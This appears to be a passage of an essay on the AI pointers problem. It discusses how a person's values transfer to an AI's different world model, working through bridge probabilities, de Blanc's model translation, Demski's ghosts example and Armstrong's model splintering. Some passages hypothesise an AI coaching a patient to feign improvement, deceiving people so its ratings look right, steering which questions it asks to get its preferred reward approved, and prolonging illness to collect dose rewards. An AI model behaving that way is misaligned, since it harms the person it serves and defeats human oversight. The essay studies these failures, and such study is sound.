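| B₃: the rest | 0.5 | 0.34 | 3.4 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

The probability of recovery is 0.27 + 0.06 + 0.17 = 0.5 on the first bridge and 0.24 + 0.19 + 0.07 = 0.5 on the second. Either way, Ana's prospects as a whole have a desirability of 5, as they did for the person before the AI was involved. Yet B₁ is much better than B₂ on the first bridge and worse on the second.

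The first bridge would suit someone who puts little weight on what Ana says about her mood while she is still sleepless and exhausted. The second would suit someone who trusts her word above everything else and suspects that the disappearance of all the symptoms together is often a passing effect of medication. The second view is odd, but consistent with all the probabilities and desirabilities the two agents started with.

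The choice of bridge can change what the AI does. Suppose it forecasts the effects of a sleep programme and of counselling, and suppose that each treatment matters to the person only through the state it leads to:

| | P(B₁) | P(B₂) | P(B₃) | Desirability, first bridge | Desirability, second bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep programme | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Counselling | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |

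An AI with the first bridge should recommend the sleep programme, and an AI with the second should recommend counselling.

The table also shows that an AI with the correct bridge would make all the forecasts in its own terms while using only the person's values. It would therefore avoid Wentworth's dilemma of choosing between the person's model and its own.

### When the finer distinctions matter

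The screening assumption is strong, because someone might value recovery at 10 on average but care a good deal about which kind it is. Recovery might be worth 12 if all of Ana's symptoms have gone (state B₁), but only 1 if she counts as recovered and still cannot sleep or get through a day's work (B₂). If recovery in B₃ is still worth 10, the average on the first bridge is also still 10, since 54 percent of recoveries happen in B₁, 12 percent in B₂ and 34 percent in B₃.

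Without the screening assumption, the desirabilities of the three states are 10.8, 0.3 and 3.4, instead of 9, 3 and 3.4. An AI that relied on the assumption would underestimate the difference between B₁ and B₂ by almost half. The earlier problem of split propositions recurs here because the AI's distinctions split them.

A finer human partition makes screening more plausible. If the person's list separates "recovers and can work again" from "recovers but stays exhausted", it captures more of what they care about, so the AI's further distinctions matter less to them. But a finer list needs more bridge probabilities. With three AI states, going from two human propositions to eight raises the number of free quantities from 2 to 14.

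### An AI that contains a copy of the person's concepts

The transfer would be easiest if the AI's algebra contained a copy of the person's. A copy matches each of the person's propositions to a different one of the AI's, preserving "and", "or" and "not". For example, if "B₁ or B₂" were the AI's copy of R, then B₃ would be its copy of "not R". All the bridge probabilities would be 0 or 1, and the AI could read off the desirabilities, which would be 10 for each of B₁ and B₂, and 0 for B₃.

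But someone still has to specify which proposition is the right copy of R. The AI can build eight propositions from its three states, and six of them could serve as the copy, all except the tautology and the impossible proposition. Requiring the copy to have the same probability as R, which is 0.5, eliminates four. The remaining two, "B₁ or B₂" and B₃, are opposites. An AI that chose the wrong one would work to keep Ana ill, even though its choice was consistent with every number it had received from the person.

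A richer set of human propositions would exclude some false copies in an algebra as small as this one, but it wouldn't help if the AI's algebra is atomless, as Bolker's theorem requires. "The first toss of this coin lands heads" also has a probability of 0.5, and an endless series of tosses can reproduce the joint probabilities of any finite set of the person's propositions. The person's desirabilities can't identify the correct copy, because the AI has no values of its own to compare them with. Only something outside the two lists of numbers, such as an observation that both agents can make, could show that R is about Ana and not about a coin.

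### De Blanc's translation between models

The method that de Blanc proposed in 2011 tries to find the bridge automatically. An agent has an old model, for which it has a utility function, and a new model, for which it has none. Each model is a finite list of states that the agent cannot observe directly. The model gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. The method has five steps:

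1. Choose a trial map from new states to old ones, and another map back. The maps may be uncertain, so a new state can correspond to one old state with a probability of 0.6 and to another with 0.4.
2. Test the maps on actions. Translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly. Then do the same in the other direction.
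3. Test them on observations. A state and its translation should lead the agent to expect to see the same things.
4. Add up the discrepancies, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Adjust the maps little by little until no small change reduces the total.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by the probabilities in the map.

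De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end and believes the corridor has four cells, but then discovers there are five.

In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent still walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

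One of the tests shows how the scoring works. If the agent starts in the new model's second cell and steps right, the new model puts it in the third cell with certainty. Going through the old model instead takes the agent to the old second cell, then to the old third, and from there back to the new third cell with a probability of only 28 percent. Some discrepancy is unavoidable because the old model has four cells and the new one has five, so the program looks for the maps that keep the total discrepancy small.

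The probabilities in the map from new states to old ones are bridge probabilities, and the last step applies the transfer formula to states. De Blanc's method therefore needs a map between the models, just as desirabilities do. It also makes the screening assumption. Suppose an agent wants to be as far east as possible, and its old model divides the world into squares ten kilometres wide. In a more detailed model, every point within a square would inherit the same value, so the agent would gain nothing by walking nine kilometres east within a square.

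De Blanc adds a way to find the map between the two models, which works because both have the same actions and observations. The view of the right-hand wall matches the right end in the new model to the right end in the old one. If the ends looked alike and the models had no common names for the two movements, a map that swapped left and right would score as well as the correct one and could send the agent to the wrong end.

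De Blanc considers only models with the same actions and observations, and leaves replacing an agent's sensors or motors to later work. This seriously limits the method in Ana's case, because the person watches her face and listens to her, while the AI might read a sleep tracker. The search also found several different solutions that no small change could improve, and de Blanc says the search becomes impractical for large models.

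The search also returns a map even when the match is poor. In the follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski objects to this feature of translation in general. There may be no good translation between two ontologies, and Demski would want an AI to fail gracefully then instead of acting on the least bad one. De Blanc's total discrepancy could serve as a warning, but someone would have to decide what total is too large.

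### What each approach costs

Desirabilities save some work. Translating the corridor agent's utility function meant choosing 31 independent numbers, 15 for the map from new cells to old ones and 16 for the map back. If the agent only has to decide whether to stand at the right end or one step short of it, two bridge probabilities are enough, each giving the probability that one of those cells is the place it wanted to reach. The saving grows quickly with the size of the model. A utility function over states has to cover every complete state, and a model with a hundred yes-or-no variables has more than 10³⁰ of them.

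This comparison is a little unfair to utility functions. A short program could cover all the states without anyone writing out 10³⁰ numbers, and a good recovery detector would be such a program. The AI can also lazily evaluate a utility function over the person's own latent variables, as Wentworth's agent does, so that it only bridges the variables its decision affects. Desirabilities clearly require less work than a utility function over complete physical worlds, but much of that reduction comes from working with the person's concepts, which a utility function can also do.

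Saving work can also conflict with using what the AI knows. To compare the sleep programme with counselling, the AI needs only two bridge probabilities, the chance of recovery given each treatment. If the person supplies them, the AI is relying on the person's forecast. To use its own forecast, the AI must calculate them from its predictions about sleep, mood and energy, so it needs bridge probabilities for every distinction in those predictions that bears on recovery. It could safely merge states in which recovery is equally probable, but it can't identify those states without already knowing the bridge probabilities.

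### The relocation argument

The claim that desirabilities only move the pointers problem can now be stated as an argument with five premises:

1. To serve a person, an AI must rank the results of its possible plans, and it predicts those results in its own propositions.
2. The person's desirabilities apply only to the person's propositions.
3. Getting from these desirabilities to a ranking of the AI's propositions takes bridge probabilities, and also values for combined propositions if the screening assumption fails.
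4. Neither the person's preferences nor the AI's world model contains these quantities.
5. Working them out means saying what the person's concepts correspond to in the AI's model, which is the pointers problem.

Writing values as desirabilities therefore moves the pointers problem from the recovery detector to the bridge without solving it. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* similarly argues that the conceptual difficulty with utility functions lies in the pointers, not in the values.

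Premise 1 has exceptions. Demski points out that an AI could follow a policy that people expect to have good results, without tracking what they care about. People would judge the policy in their own terms, so the AI would not need to rank anything. This leaves most of the AI's knowledge unused, unless people have good reason to trust policies they cannot assess in detail.

Premise 2 is true, but the person's propositions may extend further than it suggests, because they can include propositions about the AI. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. Even without understanding the theory, you might trust this psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own. Similarly, the person could have a probability that Ana has recovered given that the AI rates her recovery highly. This bridge probability lies entirely within the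 person's own algebra.

But the rating must estimate recovery, so this works only if someone has already given the AI that concept or a good substitute. Demski adds that the person must believe the AI's ratings track the truth. Agreement with the person's own ratings is not enough, because the AI could produce it by fooling the person.

The transfer formula and the two bridges for Ana establish premise 3, but the AI does not always need a full set of numbers. Under the screening assumption, it can rank B₁ above B₂ if it knows that recovery is more likely when all the symptoms remit than when only the reported mood improves. Exact probabilities matter when a plan could lead to several states, as both treatments could.

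Premise 5 is broadly right, though it makes the two tasks sound more alike than they are. A detector has to work on any complete world, while a bridge can be coarse, cover only what is at stake, and include probabilities such as 0.3 where there is doubt. So moving the problem may make it smaller. But a probability is an odd way to express some kinds of doubt. If Ana sleeps well and has energy but her mood stays flat, the person may know all the facts and still not know whether to call it recovery. A bridge probability of 0.5 would misrepresent this indecision as uncertainty about a hidden fact.

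### Could the AI already have the bridge?

Premise 4 is the easiest to attack, because an AI trained on human text may have propositions about recovery as well as sleep. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that large language models learn to simulate diverse characters while learning to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of these, the assistant. A system that can write convincingly as a friend of Ana's can presumably predict well when such a friend would say she has recovered. If someone gave it a month of records on her sleep, mood and energy and asked how likely it is that she has recovered, its answer would be a bridge probability.

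If this works, the systems people actually use do have a variable for depression, contrary to the example's assumption, and the relocation argument is much weaker. How far trained models represent human concepts is an empirical question.

It also matters whose bridge the AI has learned. Suppose the first bridge fits how half the people who write about depression think, and the second fits the other half. A model that averages the two bridges would have bridge probabilities of 0.85, 0.625 and 0.24. It would value the sleep programme at about 5.8 and counselling at about 5.5, and so recommend the sleep programme to everyone, although counselling would be better for half of them. A model that can simulate different characters might instead infer which kind of person it is helping and use that person's bridge.

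The training text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model that further training makes superintelligent has to extrapolate how its character would behave. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) argues that this extrapolation may not lead to what humanity would want on reflection, because the model's extrapolation and humanity's reflection are different processes with different biases. A bridge could have the same problem. A model may match human judgement about ordinary months in Ana's life but diverge from it when a new treatment produces a month unlike any that people have written about.

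### Could data settle it?

An AI with no concept of recovery could still learn the bridge by asking questions about things that both agents can observe. Suppose the AI and the person can both hear Ana say that her mood is better, which she does in B₁ and B₂ but never in B₃. The AI asks the person how likely Ana is to have recovered if she says this. Someone with the first bridge would answer 66 percent and someone with the second would answer 86 percent, so this one question shows which bridge the person has.

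An answer of 66 percent does not show that B₁ is better than B₂, since bridge probabilities of 0.5 for B₁ and 0.9 for B₂ would also produce it. The AI can settle this by asking about the case where Ana says her mood is better and she also sleeps well and has energy. The answer is the bridge probability for B₁, and the other two follow by arithmetic. Two answers are enough because only two quantities were free. Theorems about when two agents' latent variables must correspond might reduce the number of questions further.

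So premise 4 describes a starting position that evidence can change, and the relocation argument does not show that the pointers problem is unsolvable. But the questions worked because the person could recognise each of the AI's states from a short description. A thousand states would leave 999 quantities free, and many of the states might differ only in ways that the person cannot observe or has no opinion about. The AI could ask about a sample and assume that similar states have similar bridge probabilities, but it would then need a measure of similarity that fits the person's concept as well as its own data.

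An AI that learns from past cases has a further difficulty, because its records contain people's verdicts rather than the facts. If friends said that 90 of 100 patients in state B₁ had recovered, the AI has learned how often friends say this about patients in B₁. That gives it the bridge from B₁ to "people believe she has recovered", which is the proposition an AI could make true by deception.

An AI can also make a bridge wrong by acting on it. Demski treats Goodhart's law as the background to the whole pointers problem, taking it to mean that an approximation to someone's values is almost never good enough once a system optimises it. Suppose the second bridge is correct for people whose reported mood improves by itself, and 95 percent of them have recovered. An AI looking for the easiest way to reach B₂ might coach Ana to give cheerful answers. She would then be in B₂, with a calculated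 desirability of 9.5, but no better than before. The bridge has to hold for the states the AI brings about as well as for those it has observed, and nobody can check this from records made before the AI acted.

Finally, the AI may redraw its own states as it learns, so that "B₁" comes to cover different months from those the person was asked about. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* lists this as a separate problem, called grounding drift, and says people seldom discuss it. Zarncke suggests that any change that matters to people's values should either carry over to the concepts they have checked or make the AI less certain of those concepts. For Ana, that would mean asking the person about B₁ again.

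## Values about things the other model does not contain

In the example of Ana, the person's concept of recovery roughly matched something in the AI's model, but some human concepts match nothing in it. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what an AI should do for this person.

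### From a few ghosts to a whole morality

One answer is that the AI should do nothing, because if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy. Demski agrees in the follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* that this version of the example is harmless, then makes it harder in two steps.

Suppose that you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors. When you explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives, you mention the ghosts. Learning that the ghosts don't exist would affect most of what you say about right and wrong. Demski thinks an AI could still handle this case, as long as your beliefs already include how you would respond to the news and the AI can infer that response.

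Second, suppose that the news would leave you not knowing what to do with yourself. You would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but you don't now trust that your reaction would be a good one. Demski describes three possible reactions:

- You drop the explanations that mention ghosts and keep your other values as intact as possible, so you still think lying is wrong.
- You drop every value that you explained by ghosts. You still enjoy physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but no longer care much about truth, life, family or diligence.
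- You keep some of these values and drop others, perhaps by working out which ones you would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

Demski concludes that you would need philosophical help to choose, and calls this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

### What desirabilities settle

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory settles only some of these cases. The calculations here apply the theory to Demski's example with illustrative numbers and are not a published result.

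The theory gives no desirability to a proposition with zero probability, so "the ghosts are happy" is neither good nor bad for you once you are certain that there are no ghosts. Honesty can still have a desirability, because people can be honest whether or not ghosts exist.

Suppose that honesty is worth 8 to you if ghosts exist and 3 if they do not, and that you give ghosts a probability of 0.95 if you are honest. The desirability of honesty is then

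0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 3 = 7.75.

If you learn only that there are no ghosts, the rule for learning gives honesty a new desirability of 3. You already had this answer, because "there are no ghosts" was in your algebra before you learned it was true.

The drop from 7.75 to 3 does not show that you care less about honesty. Everything may have become worse, including lying. To find out which of Demski's reactions you have, an AI must compare honesty with its alternative:

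| | Honesty | Lying | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| If ghosts exist | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| No ghosts, and you keep your old values | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| No ghosts, and you drop what ghosts explained | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Under the third reaction, honesty would keep its advantage only if you decided that you would have valued it without the ghosts.

An AI that is certain there are no ghosts can easily supply the bridge probability, because it assigns "there are no ghosts" a probability of 1 whatever else it considers. It still needs your desirabilities for a world without ghosts, whereas in Ana's case the person had supplied the desirabilities and the AI lacked the bridge probabilities.

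You may have no desirabilities for a world without the things the other model leaves out. If you have never conceived of a world without ghosts, your algebra contains "I am honest" but not "I am honest and there are no ghosts". Learning that there are no ghosts makes you aware of a new possibility and rules out all the old ones. Bradley's rule for growing awareness preserves the ratios between old probabilities, but these ratios are undefined once the probabilities are all zero. Any desirability for honesty in the new world is consistent with everything you valued before, so the theory doesn't determine how desirable honesty is there.

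Demski's hardest case lies between these two, because you have a reaction but do not trust it. The theory can represent this distrust if you can say where careful thought might lead. Suppose you think it would lead you to value honesty without ghosts at either 6 or 0, with equal probability, and lying at 2 either way. Honesty then averages 3, so it is the better choice if you have to act at once. If you could think first, you would choose honesty when it was worth 6 and lying when honesty was worth 0, for an average of 4. Help with thinking is therefore worth 1 to you, and you would lose that gain if an AI treated your first shocked reaction as final.

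### The helper and the person helped

Wentworth suggested treating two ontologies as two languages. The AI would look for the most faithful translation of a person's values and then serve the translated values. Demski calls this the helper's perspective and rejects it as a general rule for two reasons.

The best available translation may still be a bad one. The closest match for "the ghosts are happy" in an accurate model might be "the family believes the ghosts are happy", since the belief explains what the family does. An AI that acted on this translation would try to reassure the family, which is not what they asked for. Demski would like the AI's restraint in such cases to follow from its goal instead of from an extra rule.

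Demski's other reason is that the person being helped has no particular reason to want a translation. They may be unable to understand the AI's model, but they can watch what the AI does, look at its design, and form beliefs about whether it is trying to fool them. Demski's criterion is that, according to the person's own beliefs, the AI's estimate of a latent variable must correlate robustly with the variable's true value.

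Suppose the person thinks that their own judgements about who has recovered from depression are right in 80 cases out of 100. They are choosing between two AIs:

| | Cases where it is right, in the person's view | Cases where it agrees with the person |
|---|---|---|
| First AI, whose mistakes are unrelated to the person's | 90 | 74 |
| Second AI, which repeats the person's judgement | 80 | 100 |

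The first AI agrees with the person in 74 cases, including 2 where both are wrong. Demski's criterion favours this AI, even though the second agrees with the person more often. The AI should therefore plan with the models that, by human standards, best track what people care about. The standards have to be human because a hidden variable such as depression may not objectively exist, and if it doesn't, nothing else determines which estimate of it is more accurate.

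Someone who firmly believes in ghosts would be unlikely to accept that an AI with no ghosts in its model tracks their happiness. The criterion then gives the AI nothing to maximise on the ghosts' behalf, so the AI holds back without a separate rule. But it also can't help the believer with this until they change their mind or say what they would want if they were wrong. The criterion also depends on beliefs that a persuasive AI could influence. A person might trust the AI's estimates for bad reasons, and using the word "robust" does not show how to prevent this.

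Wentworth replied to Demski that a general method for matching concepts is probably possible, as long as it can return an error when nothing matches. He agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle those errors.

### Concepts that come apart

In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for cases where a concept that was clear in one model becomes unclear in a new one. *Reward splintering for AI design* explains that most labels, such as "happiness", describe a bundle of features that usually occur together. Happy people tend to feel content, smile, and say that they are happy. When these features no longer occur together, it becomes unclear what the label applies to, and any reward defined by the label becomes unclear too.

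For example, an AI might learn from a survey how to make people happy. After each conversation, the person clicks "happy" or "disappointed", and a click on "happy" earns a reward of 1. The AI notices that people who click "happy" almost always smile. The reward could be for clicks or for smiles, but this makes no difference while the two occur together. Later, some people smile and leave before the survey, while others are bored and click at random. The AI now has to know which feature the reward was for.

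Armstrong's procedure has four steps:

1. List the possible reward functions that fit the labelled examples. Give each a weight, which is higher if the function is simple and fits closely.
2. Work out how well the AI could do by each function if it maximised that function alone. Take the weighted total, and subtract the best it could do by the weighted mixture of all of them.
3. If the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, treat the reward as splintered and act conservatively, for instance by avoiding policies that do very badly by any of the likely functions.
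4. Ask people the questions that best separate the likely functions that are hard to maximise together.

Suppose that clicks and smiles each have a weight of 0.5, and that the AI can choose among three policies with these expected rewards:

| | Clicks | Smiles | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat pleasantly and skip the survey | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Keep asking until the person clicks | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
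| Chat briefly, then ask once | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The AI could score 0.9 on either measure alone but only 0.6 on the mixture, so the difference is 0.3. If one policy had scored 0.9 on both, the difference would have been zero. A conservative AI would choose the third policy, although its average is slightly lower, and would ask people whether they care more about clicks or smiles.

The averaging formula helps explain why the original examples could not settle this. Suppose happy clicks are worth 10 when the person smiles, and only 1 percent come without a smile. Changing the value of an unsmiling click from 10 to −10 lowers the average for all happy clicks from 10 to 9.8. Two people who value unsmiling clicks at 10 and −10 respectively would therefore give the AI almost the same lessons. The difference becomes large only when unsmiling clicks become common, which the AI itself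 could cause.

Motives for honouring ghosts can diverge in the same way when a person stops believing in them. One commenter on Demski's post observed that a person who lights incense for the ghosts may also be doing it to fit in, or because they like incense. While the person believes in ghosts, all three motives are reasons to light it. Once they stop believing, someone who did it only for the ghosts has reason to stop, someone who did it to fit in has to look at what the neighbours do, and someone who likes incense has reason to carry on.

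Deciding how to extend a label is harder when the label also carries value. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. A psychologist might find it useful to distinguish these people's happiness from that of others. But if an AI concluded that people with amnesia did not have "true happiness", it could sacrifice their happiness to any other goal. The post suggests asking why people value happiness, and using their preferences about how to extend their own values, such as a preference for consistency or for respecting individuals. If these allow several answers, the post recommends that the AI use a cautious mixture of them.

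The procedure's most serious weakness, acknowledged in the post, is that asking people for advice eventually stops working. If the AI can predict that one question would lead people to favour clicks and another would lead them to favour smiles, it can choose its own reward, and get people to approve it, by choosing which question to ask. People could give it examples of manipulative questions to avoid, but a sufficiently capable AI could also predict and steer which questions they would label manipulative. After that, people can't teach it anything more, and it has to extend their values using its own judgement.

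A method that extends old labels to new cases is more convincing when the change is small. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong contrasts a car in a slightly different colour, which is plainly still a car, with extreme changes of ontology, where it can be "really not clear what to do".

### Rescuing a utility function

A bolder proposal appears in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. The article starts with someone who values heat and then learns that warm water contains only particles in disordered motion. It argues that this motion is heat, so the person has exactly what they wanted. They need not conclude that heat is an illusion and that there was never anything to value.

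To rescue a value, the person first finds out what the valued thing consists of. They then treat the new description as referring to the same thing, and attach their old feelings to that description by a deliberate rule. For example, picturing moving particles does not naturally feel warm, so the person also imagines a sensation of warmth whenever they picture the particles.

In terms of desirabilities, the rescue sets the bridge probability of "the water is hot", given enough disordered motion, at 1, so the desirability of hot water carries over unchanged. This is sensible for heat, because the new theory explains nearly everything that people used the old concept for. But the rescue needs a successor to the old concept, and ghosts have none. "The ghosts are happy" has a bridge probability of zero given anything in the AI's model, so there is no new description to attach the person's feelings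 to. The person could still rescue honesty, but only after deciding that they valued honesty itself and not the ghosts' approval of it.

The last step also relies on human feelings, through which a person can notice whether the new description still seems to be about what they cared about. An AI without these feelings might attach the value to something else that fits the old evidence equally well, especially for a concept as unclear as happiness.

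An agent could avoid this difficulty by valuing only its percepts, the raw inputs it receives. De Blanc points out that the set of possible percepts stays the same when an agent's ontology changes, and that AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, always maximises a reward it receives as an input. Someone who valued only the sensation of warmth would not need to revise their values when their theory of physics changed. But a drug that made them feel warm would satisfy them just as well, and the person who cares about ghosts explicitly wants more than a feeling.

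### How much depends on one concept

Another commenter on Demski's post doubted that people have much to fear from losing a concept. Only a few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so when the person stops believing in ghosts, the rest still guide their choices, including the wish to protect their family. One could imagine a mind whose values nearly all depended on a single concept it was bound to lose, but human minds don't seem to be like that.

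This is a good reply to the first strengthened version of the example. People often explain a value by citing something it does not depend on. For example, many people who lose their religion still love their children. Such a person is in the second row of the earlier table, where honesty keeps its advantage of 6. The reply also gives an AI a reason not to take people's explanations of their values too literally.

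The fact that each value depends on only a few concepts is less reassuring about an AI whose model differs from ours in many places at once. A person who stops believing in ghosts still has the concepts of family, friendship and honesty to rely on. If the AI's model lacks these too, then it does not help that each value depends on so few concepts.

### Which values survive

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suspects that not many human values would fit into a much more sophisticated ontology. In *Which values are stable under ontology*, Ngo gives the example of someone who disapproves of betting. "Don't bet" is hard to keep as a basic value once that person understands that every action with an uncertain result, including getting out of bed, is a kind of bet. Ngo argues that human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolved because they helped people to reproduce.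 Rules of thumb use messy concepts, which tend to break down as understanding improves. Even happiness might not make much sense to someone with a complete understanding of minds.

One commenter replied that betting is still a good category, because bets have high risks and high rewards, while buying groceries has a low risk and a moderate reward. That seems right, and it weakens the argument that concepts that are not basic are hard to care about, since tables are not basic either and people still want them. Another commenter objected to the idea that an AI might discard happiness because its best model does not need the concept. People have preferences about how others model them, and this commenter did not want to be modelled in a way that left happiness out.

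A third commenter argued that real values always survive changes in belief. People kept valuing one another after learning that human beings consist of atoms and have no immortal souls. A child who looks forward to a cake and comes home to find none learns that the world is worse than expected, but still has the same values. On this view, a believer who loses faith in God is in the same position as the child.

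Others answered that the two cases differ, because the cake is one good thing among many and the child's reasons for liking other things don't depend on it, while for some believers God is what makes other things good. One of them added that a truly committed believer cannot imagine not believing, and would not recognise the unbeliever they later became as the same agent.

Desirabilities help clarify this dispute. If the believer already assigns a desirability to honesty in a world without God, losing faith only makes that desirability relevant, and one can fairly say that their values have not changed, even if honesty is much less desirable in that world. But if the believer has never been able to imagine such a world, they had no such desirability before losing faith, and any value they later place on honesty is new. An AI could not have found it out beforehand, even if we later call it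 their "real" value all along.

Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes how two people with nearly the same values could come to disagree after adopting a new model of the mind. Both are deontologists, who believe that some kinds of act are wrong in themselves, and both oppose coercion. They then come to think of a mind as a group of smaller agents, one of which may pressure the others, for instance by making them feel guilty. They have to decide whether that counts as coercion. One decides that only coercing other people is wrong, and continues to force himself to do his duty. The other decides that coercion within a mind matters too, and puts less pressure on herself to do her duty. Ngo doubts that there is only one reasonable answer.

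An AI that knew everything the two valued beforehand might have had no way to predict this difference. If it had used the same rule to extend "coercion" for both of them, it would have been wrong about at least one.

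## Separating what people value from what they believe

Even if all of a person's concepts have exact counterparts in the AI's model, the AI cannot simply copy the person's desirabilities. Like the 8 for Ana's medicine, they may rest on mistaken beliefs.

Suppose the person values Ana's recovery at 10 and her staying ill at 0, and thinks a drug has a 0.9 chance of curing her and counselling has a 0.5 chance. By the averaging formula, "Ana takes the drug" has a desirability of 9 and "Ana has counselling" has a desirability of 5. The AI correctly estimates the drug's chance at 0.2 and counselling's at 0.5. If it copies the person's desirabilities for the two treatments, it will choose the drug. If it copies only the desirability of recovery and uses its own probabilities, the drug has a desirability of 2 and counselling has a desirability of 5, so it will choose counselling.

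An AI that copied the 9 would be treating a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix the two, whether people write them or an AI learns them. In their simple example, even a slight mixture makes an AI that maximises the reward do badly by the person's true goals.

In Ana's case, a small error in an AI's reward can have a large effect. Suppose the AI gets a reward of 10 if she recovers, plus 0.1 for each dose she takes, and that treatment stops once she is well. It would then get 12 for curing her after 20 doses, but 20 for keeping her ill for 200 doses.

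If the AI has all of the person's desirabilities, it can work out which beliefs went into them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* rearranges the averaging formula to give

P(A) = [U(T) − U(not A)] / [U(A) − U(not A)],

which works whenever A and "not A" differ in desirability. For Ana's recovery, the original table gives (5 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.5. To use this method, the AI needs the right numbers, and it needs to know which of them to keep when it replaces the person's beliefs with its own.

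### Where beliefs drop out

Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms treat "Ana recovers" and "Ana takes the drug" alike, without marking the first as an end and the second as a means.

Schwarz looks for the belief-free part of desirability in maximally specific propositions, or possible worlds. A proposition that can come true in only one way has nothing to average over, so probabilities can't affect its desirability. Schwarz calls the desirabilities of worlds an agent's basic values, V. If there are finitely many worlds, then

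U(A) = V(w₁) P(w₁ | A) + V(w₂) P(w₂ | A) + …

and the AI should keep V and replace P. But an atomless algebra contains no maximally specific propositions.

Broome discusses the same difficulty in politics. Some economists want governments to respect what people want without deferring to their beliefs about how to get it. This requires outcomes whose value does not depend on anyone's beliefs, and the obvious objection is that "it is never certain what good or harm can result from anything". Broome thinks this objection is strong but perhaps not conclusive, because complete worlds might serve as the outcomes. He adds that an atomless algebra contains no propositions that could play this role.

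An atomless algebra can have a level where desirabilities don't depend on beliefs, although the axioms don't guarantee one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines a proposition as having uniform utility if the agent doesn't care how it comes true. If every kind of recovery is worth 10 to a person, the desirability of recovery is an average of tens. It stays at 10 however likely the person thinks each kind is, even though recovery can be divided into finer propositions without end.

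The textbook calls a proposition a concern if it settles everything the agent ultimately cares about. Its example is someone who cares only about avoiding pain and being admired, and who therefore has four concerns:

| | Admired | Not admired |
|---|---|---|
| Free from pain | 5 | 0 |
| In pain | 1 | −5 |

"I am in pain" is not a concern, because its desirability depends on how likely someone in pain is to be admired. Its desirability is 0.4 for a person who expects people in pain to be admired nine times in ten and −4.4 for a person who expects this one time in ten, even though both want the same things. The values of the four concerns are compatible with any beliefs, so they are the right values for an AI to copy.

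The AI can look for concerns by asking the person to compare different ways a proposition could be true. "Ana takes the drug" fails this test because the person would much rather she take it and recover than take it and stay ill. "Ana recovers" passes if the person doesn't care whether she recovers with or without the drug, but it may fail when the AI asks whether the recovery lasts. No finite number of questions can prove that a proposition has uniform utility, and someone who cares about 20 independent yes-or-no matters has more than a million concerns. However, the AI needs uniformity only across the distinctions that its plans affect. The screening assumption is that the person's propositions have this uniformity, so they are specific enough where it holds.

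### Two readings of the same preferences

Even after the AI finds the right propositions, the person's preferences may fit more than one set of numbers. Broome gives Bolker's uniqueness theorem, which describes all the alternatives. If P and U represent an agent's preferences, then another pair, P* and U*, represents the same preferences exactly when there are four numbers a, b, c and d such that

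P*(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d)

U*(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d)

for every proposition A that the agent ranks. The numbers must meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is greater than 0, which keeps the ranking from reversing.
- cU(T) + d equals 1, which makes the new probability of the tautology 1.
- cU(A) + d is greater than 0 for every A, which keeps all the new probabilities positive.

If c is 0, then d must be 1, so the probabilities stay the same and the values only change scale, as the walker's did when the scale ran from 1 to 5. If c is not 0, the probabilities and values change together.

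Suppose the person distinguishes three outcomes for Ana and doesn't care how each comes about. A full recovery is worth 10, a partial one 5 and no recovery 0, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The tautology is then worth 5. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.5, which meet all three conditions:

| | P | U | cU + d | P* | U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 0.25 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 6.67 |
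| Partial recovery | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| No recovery | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The original numbers give a neutral reading of the person, and the new ones give a hopeful reading. On the neutral reading, the person thinks full recovery and no recovery are equally likely. On the hopeful reading, they think full recovery is three times as likely as no recovery, but see less difference in value between a full recovery and a partial one. Both readings rank all propositions in the same order. For example, "a full recovery or none" is worth 5 on both, the same as a partial recovery.

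The difference matters once the AI uses its own probabilities. Suppose it predicts that a treatment has a 0.6 chance of full recovery and a 0.4 chance of no recovery, while Ana is certain to recover partially without it. The treatment is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on the neutral reading and 0.6 × 6.67 = 4 on the hopeful one. A partial recovery is worth 5 on both, so the AI should treat her only if the neutral reading is right. The readings disagree whenever the AI's probability of full recovery is between 0.5 and 0.75.

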